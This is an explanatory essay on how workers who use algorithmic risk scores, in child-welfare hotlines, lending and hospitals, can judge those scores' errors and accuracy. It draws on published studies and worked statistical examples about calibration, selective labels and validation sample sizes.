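Workers corrected overestimates much less than underestimates. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the highest band of scores. Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 14,475 referrals and adjusted for the displayed score, the month, the supervisor and the details of the referral. Workers were about 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high.

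Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to recognise, or that staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger. Both explanations are plausible. A list of past referrals directly contradicts a low score, but a high score for a family with little in its file could still be right, because the tool may have used a record the worker hasn't seen.

The asymmetry can be reversed in other jobs. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced incorrect recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high by mistake, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. An employer therefore can't assume that its staff will catch the more harmful kind of error. In Allegheny, more than half of the wrongly labelled mandatory referrals still led to an investigation,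 though some of those families may have needed one anyway.

### Whether experience helped

Many Allegheny workers had screened calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might explain why the workers could correct its errors. If so, that ability would disappear as those workers left.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by dividing 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300, and the other 49 were temporary or occasional staff. Junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners' did. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners and 0.8 for senior ones, after adjusting for case details.

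Senior screeners, junior screeners and temporary staff responded to underestimated scores in much the same way. On referrals without the mandatory label, the chance of investigation was higher when the score was too low, by 14 percentage points for senior screeners, 15 for junior screeners and 14 for temporary staff. On referrals with the label, the chance of investigation was 5 points lower for senior screeners when the score was too high, and no lower for the other groups. This difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

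These results suggest that people trained after the tool was introduced can also work around its errors. Experience may still matter, because a supervisor made the final decision on every referral, and new staff sat within earshot of colleagues who had done the job for years. An office staffed entirely by people who had always had the score might do worse. Cheng and Chouldechova also caution that they studied patterns in decisions and could not say which decisions were better for the children.

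### Overrides and the racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found that workers reduced a racial disparity in the tool's scores, a finding that is often relevant to arguments for keeping people involved in such decisions. The researchers considered a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every referral with a score of 15 or more and close the rest. They applied it to referrals from August 2016 to May 2018 on about 26,000 Black and 22,000 white children, counting a child again for each new referral. Under the rule, the county would have investigated 71 percent of the Black children and 51 percent of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers who had the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points.

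Before the tool, the gap had been 11.3 points. The fall from 20 to 9 therefore compares real decisions with a policy the county never adopted, and the gap fell by only about two points over time. The result also depends on the threshold. The researchers had good reasons for choosing 15, where the tool's "high risk" band began, but they note it produced the second-largest gap of any threshold from 10 upwards. Workers' decisions had the smaller gap at every threshold the researchers tried.

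The finding doesn't show that workers recognised which scores were unfair. The table uses the published figures to separate the children who would have been investigated under the rule from those who would not.

| Share of children whom workers investigated | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Among those the rule would have investigated | 69% | 65% |
| Among those the rule would have closed | 45% | 40% |
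| All | 62% | 53% |

Within each row, workers were somewhat more likely to investigate the Black children. The overall gap shrank because workers departed from the rule so often, in both directions and for both groups. Decisions that follow a score only loosely reproduce only part of its disparities, and deciding every case by coin toss would remove the gap entirely.

The interviews give some evidence that workers corrected scores more deliberately. Some workers said they discounted scores that seemed to come from a family's use of public services, and five considered whether racial bias had affected the report. But a supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues also found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than workers did. They argue that workers had different aims, such as a child's immediate safety,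 so predicting those outcomes would be an incomplete test of workers' decisions.

The input fault further complicates the comparison because the researchers used corrected scores to work out what the rule would have done. Some of the apparent disagreements were therefore with a score the worker had never seen. Cheng and Chouldechova also found that scores were more likely to be too high on white children's referrals than on Black children's. At the same displayed score, workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral on a Black child, but adjusting for whether the score was too high or too low reduced the difference to 0.2 points. Someone who looked only at displayed scores and decisions could have blamed the workers for a difference that came largely from the software.

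The county later sent the first group of researchers an updated dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found that the main results held, with minor changes.

### Better decisions in a randomised trial

The strongest evidence that a score can improve decisions comes from the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills. Over 17 months, the county randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to be discussed by teams with or without access to the score. A household kept its assignment if a new report came in. When teams had access to the score, they recorded it in at least 73 percent of discussions.

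Grimon and Mills then tracked the children's hospital visits and combined six kinds associated with maltreatment, including injuries and substance exposure, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score, which is about a ninth of the difference between children who later entered foster care and those who did not. The result was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 percent, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if the tool had no effect (p = 0.068).

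The teams investigated about as many children as before and, surprisingly, were no more likely to investigate those with high scores, but they made better choices about whom to investigate. Children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards than the corresponding children in the control group, and investigators found injuries more often when they visited. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left workers freer to think about the new report, which the tool had no access to.

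This result is good for the children, but it doesn't show whether the teams could recognise a wrong score, because the trial compared having a score with not having one. Nobody deliberately displayed incorrect scores or recorded whether workers noticed them. Grimon and Mills say they cannot rule out that seeing a score of any value helped by drawing attention to family history. When the software failed and the team saw no number, children did about as well as in the control group. This suggests that trying to consult the tool was not enough to help, but a false number might still have had some of the same effect as a true one.

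A third group of households with scrambled scores would help separate these explanations. If their children did as well as those in households with real scores, the benefit would have come from the prompt. If they did worse, the accuracy of the score would matter, though we would still need to ask workers to learn whether they could tell real scores from scrambled ones. Researchers could hardly justify this experiment on live child-protection cases, but they could run it with closed files.

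### Mornings with the score, afternoons without

Another county provides weaker evidence on how users respond over time. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Vaithianathan helped develop the AFST.

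They report that access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk referrals, with no corresponding change for high-risk ones, and that the effect faded. In their most fully adjusted model, using the tool lowered the investigation rate by about 7 percentage points more for low-risk referrals than for very-low-risk ones, but this estimate was only weakly significant.

The study's design makes even this uncertain. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon sessions changed after the launch. But according to the limitations section, the researchers could not make that comparison, because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. The results therefore depend heavily on the morning and afternoon sessions being alike, which they were not entirely. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals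 and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was 11 in both. The allegations, and who had reported them, also differed somewhat between the two.

Teams consulted the score more often as time went on, so the fading, if it was real, didn't happen because they stopped looking. They may have learned what score to expect, decided that it added little, or judged it unreliable. We can't tell from the study whether that last judgment would have been sound, because we would need to know which scores were wrong and whether workers trusted those less.

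### When the person being scored finds the error

The person being scored is sometimes better able to spot a wrong input than the staff who use the score. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, has written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole after COMPAS rated him high-risk. Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his assessment form, which staff had not corrected. He compared his form with those of other prisoners and concluded that this answer had a large effect on the score. But he could not show the parole board how large, because the company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret.

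Rodríguez knew the facts of his own life better than any caseworker could. He could also see his completed form and compare it with other prisoners' forms, using real cases in place of the probes he couldn't run. Most families whom a hotline scores can do neither. In Colorado, many never learn that anyone reported them, so they can't point out that a record belongs to someone else. A lender or clinic could often do better by reading the main inputs back to the applicant or patient before relying on the score.

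## Judging accuracy without learning the outcomes

A caseworker who catches one miscalculated score still doesn't know how often the scores are wrong. Finding out would require comparing many scores with what later happened, which frontline users often can't do. A call screener who closes a referral may never hear of the family again. Users still judge the system's accuracy, often by how well its scores match the judgments they feel sure about.

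### When agreement is a good guide

Users can reasonably judge a score by whether it agrees with their own judgment, up to a point. If a nurse is nearly always right about which patients are in serious trouble, a score that keeps rating those patients as safe is probably bad.

Suppose a caseworker confidently makes 100 yes/no judgments and gets 80 right, without knowing which 80. Three tools judge the same cases. Tools A and B make their errors independently of the caseworker, so each is equally accurate on the cases the caseworker got right and the ones she got wrong. Tool C shares the caseworker's bias; perhaps both assume that any family with a long record is dangerous.

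| Tool | Right on the caseworker's 80 correct cases | Right on the caseworker's 20 errors | Accuracy | Agreement with the caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 18 | 90% | 74% |
| B | 48 | 12 | 60% | 56% |
| C | 76 | 0 | 76% | 96% |

The caseworker and a tool agree when both are right or both are wrong. With A, they agree in 72 + 2 = 74 cases. A caseworker who prefers the tool that agrees with them more often would correctly choose A over B, but would also choose C over A, even though C is less accurate. C makes all 20 of the caseworker's mistakes, and each one counts as agreement.

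Agreement also becomes less informative as the caseworker's judgment gets worse. A caseworker who got only 50 of the 100 cases right would agree with A and B equally often, on 50 cases each.

If the errors are independent and the caseworker is right 80 percent of the time, a tool with accuracy *a* will agree with the caseworker at a rate of 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), or 0.2 + 0.6*a*. An agreement rate of 74 percent therefore implies an accuracy of 90 percent. But the caseworker would need outcomes to learn the 80 percent figure, and can't tell from the agreement rate whether the errors are independent.

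Users' errors often won't be independent of the system's. A company that trains a CV scorer on its past hires will teach it the preferences of its own recruiters, who will then find its scores sensible. Child welfare call screeners and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) both rely heavily on a family's past referrals, so a misleading record can distort both the screeners' judgments and the tool's scores.

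### Three models with the same accuracy

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people use agreement in this way. Participants recruited online read 22 facts about a couple at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They gave their own answer, saw a model's answer, and then gave a final one.

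For the first phase, the researchers chose 20 cases on which people in a pilot study had felt confident and at least 80 percent had given the same answer. The majority was wrong on six of them, so even widely shared confidence was not a very reliable sign that an answer was right.

In the first experiment, 301 people each worked with one of three models. All three models were right on 14 of the 20 cases, but Lu and Yin set them to agree with the majority on 40, 70 or 100 percent of cases. They kept accuracy equal by making each model contradict the majority as often when the majority was right as when it was wrong. The model that always agreed therefore made the same six mistakes as most people, while the model that agreed least was right on those six cases and wrong on six others.

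Participants did not learn any outcomes. They then judged ten more cases, which the pilot had shown to be hard, and all three models now gave identical answers. People who had used the most agreeable model were more likely to switch from their own answer to the model's than people who had used the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation. The more a model had agreed with people, the more they relied on it, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They also rated a more agreeable model as more accurate, competent and reliable, even though a model that agrees with people more often can correct fewer of their mistakes.

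A second experiment, with 466 people, used models that agreed with the majority on 50 or 80 percent of the first 20 cases and were right on 50 or 80 percent of them. Before the ten hard cases, the researchers told participants how accurate their model had been so far. People relied more on the model with the higher accuracy. Earlier agreement no longer had a detectable effect on reliance, though people who learned that their model was 80 percent accurate still rated it as more competent if it had agreed with them more. Lu and Yin suggest that people may start to doubt themselves when they learn that a model was usually right despite often contradicting them.

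This is encouraging, because an employer can give staff an accuracy figure much more easily than it can retrain their intuition. But participants would presumably have followed a misleading figure just as readily. A supplier's figure may come from a different population, and a figure based on 20 cases, as in this study, could be far from the long-run accuracy.

The third experiment varied how sure people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less when it contradicted their confident judgments, but only if they had also been confident in most of the judgments it agreed with. If they had been unsure about most of those judgments, the contradictions had no detectable effect. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they are sure of. New call screeners could easily be in that position.

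### Agreement and re-arrest scores

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result from an experiment with risk scores, in which 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be re-arrested within three years. They made a prediction, saw a model's estimated probability, and could then revise their answer. The first phase included ten hard cases, and the researchers arranged for the model to match each person's yes/no answer on one, five or nine of them.

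The amount of agreement hardly changed how much people relied on the model afterwards. But among people who did not learn the outcomes, those whose model had agreed with them on five hard cases were more confident in their own predictions than those whose model had agreed on one, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Agreement on nine cases may have raised confidence a little further. The researchers found no such effect among people who learned the outcomes.

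Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. In Lu and Yin's study, the models' predictions differed from people's judgments on cases where people felt sure, whereas Fogliato and colleagues varied how often the model's predictions matched people's judgments on hard cases. Fogliato and colleagues also told everyone beforehand that the model was well calibrated, which may have reduced the influence of agreement, as Lu and Yin's accuracy figure did.

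The rise in confidence matters even if reliance doesn't change. When the model agreed with participants on the hard cases, they became more confident in their judgments, though only 45 percent of those judgments were right, slightly worse than a coin toss. A caseworker who takes a matching score as confirmation may search less carefully for contrary evidence.

### An adviser that is always wrong

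People can be unable to tell an adviser that is always right from one that is always wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on advice from language models. In the third, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then received advice on five of them. On the first four, the advice supported the right answer every time for some students and a wrong answer every time for others. Only half the groups were told the correct answer after each question.

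On the fifth question, the model always argued for the wrong answer to a student who had been right and very confident. Other groups got a one-line message with the supposed correct answer instead of an argument. The table shows how many students ended up choosing the wrong answer.

| Type of advice | Students learned the correct answers? | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
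|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | no | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message | yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message | no | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the consistently right adviser far more often than the consistently wrong one. Without it, they followed the wrong one slightly more often (48 percent versus 38 percent), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Feedback also had a drawback, because the 67 percent were students whose adviser had earned their trust and then talked them out of a correct answer.

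People sometimes followed an adviser despite doubting its accuracy. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students reported that the consistently wrong adviser made more errors than the consistently right one. On the final question, which they had felt unsure about, they still adopted the inaccurate adviser's answer 89 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the accurate one.

Jones and colleagues deliberately made agreement useless as a clue to accuracy. Every adviser agreed with the student on two of the four early questions and disagreed on the other two, and students were confidently wrong about half of those questions. Frontline users may do better if their confident judgments are usually right. Jones and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people learned to judge human advisers without feedback when the advice was a number, such as the date of a historical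 event. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 is plainly unreliable, and a score can occasionally be just as obviously wrong.

In the study, students mostly discussed reasoning questions with a model instructed to persuade them. A risk score comes without arguments, so applying the results to call screeners or loan officers is an inference. The study's one-line messages are closest to a bare score. Students followed these less often than advice given in conversation, but here too the adviser's record made a clear difference only when students learned the correct answers.

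### Why overall impressions mislead

Another approach is to ask people how accurate a score has been. Green and Chen did this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) with 1,156 people who predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, and 732 who predicted whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases. Most saw a risk score, in one of five formats, and at the end they rated its accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions.

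People's ratings of the score did not rise with its performance in any format. When they made their own prediction before seeing the score, they rated it as less accurate if it had done better. More confident people did not perform better themselves, and in two of the loan formats they did worse.

However, everyone in each setting used the same risk score, so its accuracy varied only because people saw different sets of 40 cases. On Green and Chen's scale, where perfect predictions get 1, the pretrial score averaged about 0.80, and the random choice of cases would typically have moved that by only about 0.03. The study therefore doesn't show that people would fail to tell a good system from a terrible one. The result for self-assessment is harder to dismiss, because participants presumably differed in skill as well as in luck.

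One group learned what had happened after each prediction. They were no better at judging accuracy, and they predicted less well than people who saw the same score without outcomes (0.751 against 0.774 in the pretrial setting). After the first outcome, many started to predict 0 or 100 percent more often. This mistake is understandable because a defendant either breaks the terms or doesn't, so an estimate of 30 percent can look wrong whatever happens, even if exactly 30 percent of similar defendants break them.

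Correcting a system's errors can also distort a user's impression of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 people reviewed 90 images in which software had supposedly marked every human face. Some only reported whether each result was right, while others also fixed the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes. The software was right 80 percent of the time in each of the three rounds.

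People who fixed the mistakes were more likely to think the software had got worse. They also tended to give lower estimates of its accuracy, though that difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). In an earlier study by the same team, which varied the software's accuracy over time, people who made corrections trusted the system less and underestimated its accuracy, whether or not it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues think spending time on an error makes it easier to remember.

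Even people who made no corrections had trouble tracking the software's accuracy. Participants' estimates fell between the first round and the third, although accuracy was constant and anyone can see whether a box surrounds a face. When the researchers repeated the experiment with software that sorted textbook passages by subject, the estimates rose, although accuracy was again constant. Making corrections had no detectable effect in that task, perhaps because people were choosing which words best indicated the subject, which is partly a matter of opinion.

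A caseworker who spends hours reporting faulty scores may come to think the system is worse than it is. A colleague who rarely examines the scores could make the opposite mistake. Users can guard against both by keeping a written count of the cases they check, including the uneventful ones that are easy to forget, and of the errors they find.

### Which jobs teach sound judgment

These experiments mostly tested people with no experience of the task, and a veteran's confidence might deserve more weight. Although the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Gary Klein for studying skilled professionals such as firefighters, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions under which it does. The work must contain regular patterns, so that what a person can observe is a reliable sign of the outcome. The person must also have had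 long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein warned that feeling confident is not evidence that either condition holds.

The table applies these conditions to four frontline jobs. The entries are rough, and a particular workplace could be better or worse.

| User and score | Are the patterns regular? | Is the feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse, risk of sudden deterioration | Fairly, because many illnesses produce recognisable signs | Often within hours, but treatment may prevent the predicted event |
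| Loan officer, risk of default | Partly, though job loss and illness are hard to foresee | After months or years, and only for approved loans |
| Recruiter, suitability for a job | Weakly, because performance also depends on the manager and the team | After months, and only for people the employer hired |
| Call screener, removal from home within two years | Weakly, because much can change in two years | Slow, and the screener's own decision can affect the outcome |

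The nurse comes closest to meeting both conditions. But a nurse who treats a patient early because of a high score may see the patient recover and conclude that the score was a false alarm.

A job can also meet the conditions for one kind of judgment but not another. When investigators visit a family the next day and find an injured child, the screener can quickly learn that the call was as urgent as it sounded, if the office passes the news back. Years of such feedback could make a screener good at recognising immediate danger, but the screener would learn much less from it about which children a court will remove two years later. If the score agrees with the screener's sense of immediate danger, that is therefore weak evidence that the score predicts removal well. Allegheny's screeners often made sensible decisions when the AFST's scores were too low, but they couldn't tell from this how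 accurate the tool was overall.

Even prompt feedback can make people follow an AI's advice more or less closely. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) found that people followed the advice more closely when they saw the outcome after each of a dozen speed-dating predictions. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of re-arrest predictions, feedback made participants follow the advice less. The AI in the dating study was better than people on average, whereas two-thirds of the re-arrest cases in the feedback phase were hard ones on which two similar models disagreed. People in both studies may have been responding sensibly to what they saw, but a dozen or so cases are too few to establish how accurate a system is. In the dating study, feedback also had only a modest effect on the accuracy of people's own predictions.

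An employer can partly make up for slow feedback by using old cases. Lu and Yin suggest having people judge past cases and then telling them how they did. A screener could read 100 closed referrals, seeing only what was known on the day of the call, record a decision and a level of confidence for each, and learn the outcomes that afternoon. The employer could then see how often the screener's confident judgments are right, which can't be learned from how often the screener agrees with a score.

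If the office also has the tool's answers for those referrals, it can start with the cases where the screener and the tool disagreed. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect which is more accurate. The invented caseworker and Tool A disagreed on 26 cases, of which A had 18 right and the caseworker 8. Looking up those 26 outcomes would show that A was ahead by ten cases in 100, but establishing that A was right on 90 of the 100 would require the other 74 outcomes too.

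## Checking scores against recorded outcomes

The Colorado display that Grimon and Mills describe puts the chance of removal within two years at 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. A worker who followed enough children with each score could check those figures by counting how many entered foster care within two years.

### Keeping the log

The worker first writes down what will count as the outcome and how long to wait for it, such as any foster placement within two years of the referral. This choice can change the result a good deal. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*) tested a hospital score that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, against three standard definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.85 under one definition and 0.94 under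 another, so someone who chose the definition after seeing the results could make the same system look good or outstanding.

From then on, the worker records every score before the decision, along with the date, the version and the displayed percentage. The log has to include every case, even the uneventful ones. Children in the Colorado trial appeared on 2.2 referrals each on average, and counting a child several times can distort a small log, so the worker also needs a rule for repeat referrals. The simplest is to count only each child's first referral.

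Workers must also wait for the outcomes. A child scored in December 2026 has no complete result until December 2028, and a worker who counts removals sooner will get a rate that is too low. At the Wisconsin agency, most case managers left within two years, so few would have stayed long enough to see the results of their first scores.

Once the two years are up, the worker can compare the removal rate at each score with the displayed percentage, and calculate the AUC.

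### What one worker's log can show

Suppose one worker has followed 50 children with a score of 20 and 50 with a score of 15, and the results match the display exactly. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true removal rates that fit the counts. It also shows what 25 such workers would get by combining their logs.

| Log | Score | Removals | Observed rate | 95% interval |
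|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 20 | 24 of 50 | 48% | 35% to 61% |
| One worker | 15 | 7 of 50 | 14% | 7% to 26% |
| 25 workers | 20 | 600 of 1,250 | 48% | 45% to 51% |
| 25 workers | 15 | 175 of 1,250 | 14% | 12% to 16% |

For large samples, the interval is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of children. With 600 removals among 1,250 children, that is 48 percent plus or minus 2.8 points. The table uses Wilson's method, a variant that works better for small samples. Because n is under a square root, having 25 times as many children makes the interval only about five times narrower.

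One worker's log is enough to show that a score of 20 means more risk than a 15, since the two intervals don't overlap. It can't confirm the 48 percent figure, because true rates of 36 or 60 percent would also fit the count. It also can't confirm the displayed figure of under 0.5 percent for a score of 1. If none of 50 children with that score entered care, the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent by the rule of three.

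Even a small log of outcomes can expose a gross error. The language model in the cancer study gave 69 percent of patients a risk of death above 50 percent, but only 16 percent of all patients died, so at most 23 percent of the high-risk group died (16 / 69). A clinician who logged 50 patients from that group would, on average, have recorded at most about 12 deaths, while the scores implied more than 25.

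In the lower Colorado bands, outcome rates at neighbouring scores differ by only about one percentage point, which is too little for any individual to notice. An office would need roughly 18,000 children at each of two scores to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 13 and 14 percent.

A worker needs time to see even 50 children with the same score. If each score covers one child in twenty, the worker has to see about 1,000 scored children to find 50 who scored 20.

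The intervals also assume that the cases are independent, but children in the same family are not. The average referral in the Colorado trial listed 2.24 children, usually with similar scores, and a court that removes one child may well remove the others. At the extreme, if siblings always had the same outcome, 50 children would provide only as much information as about 22 independent cases, and the worker's interval for a score of 20 would widen to between 29 and 67 percent.

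The check also assumes that the worker knows every outcome. If five of the 50 families have moved away and the worker counts 24 removals among the rest, the real total could be anything from 24 to 29.

The worker can also calculate an AUC from these 100 children. Pairing each of the 31 who entered care with each of the 69 who did not makes 2,139 pairs. The child who entered care has the higher score in 1,032 pairs, the same score in 925 and the lower score in 182. Counting ties as half, the AUC is (1,032 + 462.5) / 2,139, or about 0.70. The tool's developers reported 0.76, but their figure covers all 20 scores, including easy comparisons such as a 20 with a 1. This log has only 15s and 20s, so its lower AUC doesn't mean that the tool falls short of the reported figure.

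### How many cases a validation needs

An external validation tests a scoring model on cases that its developers did not use to build it. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published medical models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large set of real records. They concluded that a validation needs at least 100 people who have the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. Under the usual guideline, it also needs at least 100 people who do not have the outcome.

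About 2 percent of the children in the Colorado trial entered care during the trial. At that rate, an office would need about 5,000 children to see 100 removals, though the rate over a full two years would be higher. Even then, the result would be fairly rough, because with 100 children who entered care and 100 who did not, an AUC of 0.76 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.69 to 0.83.

Checking calibration takes many cases. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validations of a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. They assumed the model was perfectly calibrated and gave each validation 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5 percent, the apparent risk varied from about 0 to 30 percent between validations, purely by chance.

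Rules of thumb for calibration curves therefore set a minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the number for each model from how common the outcome is, how well the model is likely to rank cases and how widely its predictions are spread. For the COVID-19 model, 347 patients would be enough to estimate the AUC with reasonable precision. Checking calibration across the whole range of predictions would require 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. The number would be higher if the predictions were closer together.

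These calculations deal only with chance. Users can also misjudge the scores because some outcomes are missing, decisions change the outcomes, or users have recorded the wrong outcome. Collecting more cases does not solve any of these problems.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants get the same score, and the screen shows a 10 percent risk of default for each. Loan officers interview them all, approve 600 and refuse 400. Thirty of the 600 default, which is 5 percent, so the predicted risk seems to be twice the true risk. But the officers may have picked the safer applicants by noticing things in the interviews that the score doesn't use. If 70 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the total would be 100 in 1,000, as predicted.

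The true default rate among all applicants can't be determined from the log. It could be as low as 3 percent, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, or as high as 43 percent, if all of them would have. The range would be the same with 100,000 applicants in the same proportions.

This is the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gave it that name, illustrates it with bail decisions, and proposes a partial solution called contraction, which uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose applicants go to whichever loan officer is free. A lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 applicants. A strict officer approves 700 of another 1,000, and 55 of those default. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 900 and drops the 200 with the worst scores. If fewer than 55 of the remaining 700 defaulted, selecting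 applicants by score would have worked better than the strict officer's judgment. The comparison uses only known outcomes, but it works only if chance decides which officer sees which applicant. It doesn't show whether the 10 percent is correct, because it tests only how well the score selects applicants.

Other methods produce a range instead of a single answer. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) assumes a limit on how far unseen outcomes differ from seen ones. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would have defaulted between one and four times as often as approved ones, the true rate in the example lies between 5 and 11 percent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact figures by assuming more: that among applicants with the same recorded facts, approval was unrelated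 to who would default, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails if officers learn something useful from an interview.

The lender could get better evidence by approving 100 of the 400 refused applicants at random. If 18 of them defaulted, the true default rate for all 1,000 applicants would probably lie between about 8 and 14 percent. This would cost the lender money. A child-welfare agency that did the same would send investigators to families its own staff saw no reason to visit.

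Missing outcomes are harder to notice at a hotline than in lending. A refused loan obviously has no repayment record, but a closed referral normally appears as a child who did not enter care. The Colorado county investigated only about 30 percent of referrals. Before comparing removal rates with the displayed percentages, a worker there would have to find out whether those percentages describe all referred children or only those the county investigated.

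### Acting on the score

Suppose a ward's scoring system gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk of deteriorating, and 40 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Nurses and doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of those cases. The log then shows 20 deteriorations, so the score seems to double the true risk, even though it would have matched the log if the staff had treated no one.

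Acting on a score can also make it look more accurate than it is. An investigator who visits a family because of a high score may find grounds for removal that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that the visit may also reduce the danger to the child. A worker can't tell from the removal rate which effect is larger.

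Hospitals can avoid both distortions by running a system silently, which means calculating the scores but not showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues tested their sepsis score this way. The Colorado trial allowed a similar check because the tool also scored children in the control group without showing the teams the results. Later hospital records showed more harm among the children in that group with higher scores. Frontline users usually can't hide scores from themselves, but they can ask whether their employer has stored any that nobody saw.

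### Recording the wrong outcome

A user with complete records of thousands of cases can still check the score against the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that health-care organisations used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The system predicted the cost of a patient's care. Black patients often cost less than equally ill white patients because they had less access to care, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

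A clinic that logged these scores and compared them with the next year's bills could have found close agreement and concluded that the system worked well. To check whether the scores reflected patients' health, it would have needed to compare them with signs of illness, such as uncontrolled blood pressure. Nurses who knew the patients might have suspected a problem when someone very ill got a low score, but a log of costs would have made them look wrong.

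After a hotline call, an agency can often protect a child without separating the family. A worker who checks scores only against removals will count a high score for such a child as a false alarm, even if the child was in real danger and the agency's visit helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call screeners treated as high-risk but a model trained on removals did not. Recording a second outcome, such as whether the agency offered services, would help, though agency staff also decide who gets them.

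### The Epic sepsis score

Epic Systems supplies electronic patient records to a large share of American hospitals. In 2018, it released a scoring system that rates each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the system by the time a large independent test appeared.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the system flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

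Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, which explains much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said this amounted to predicting which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

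Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would do both, but it would also miss more than 67 percent of the patients with sepsis. The AUC would not change, because it takes every threshold into account.

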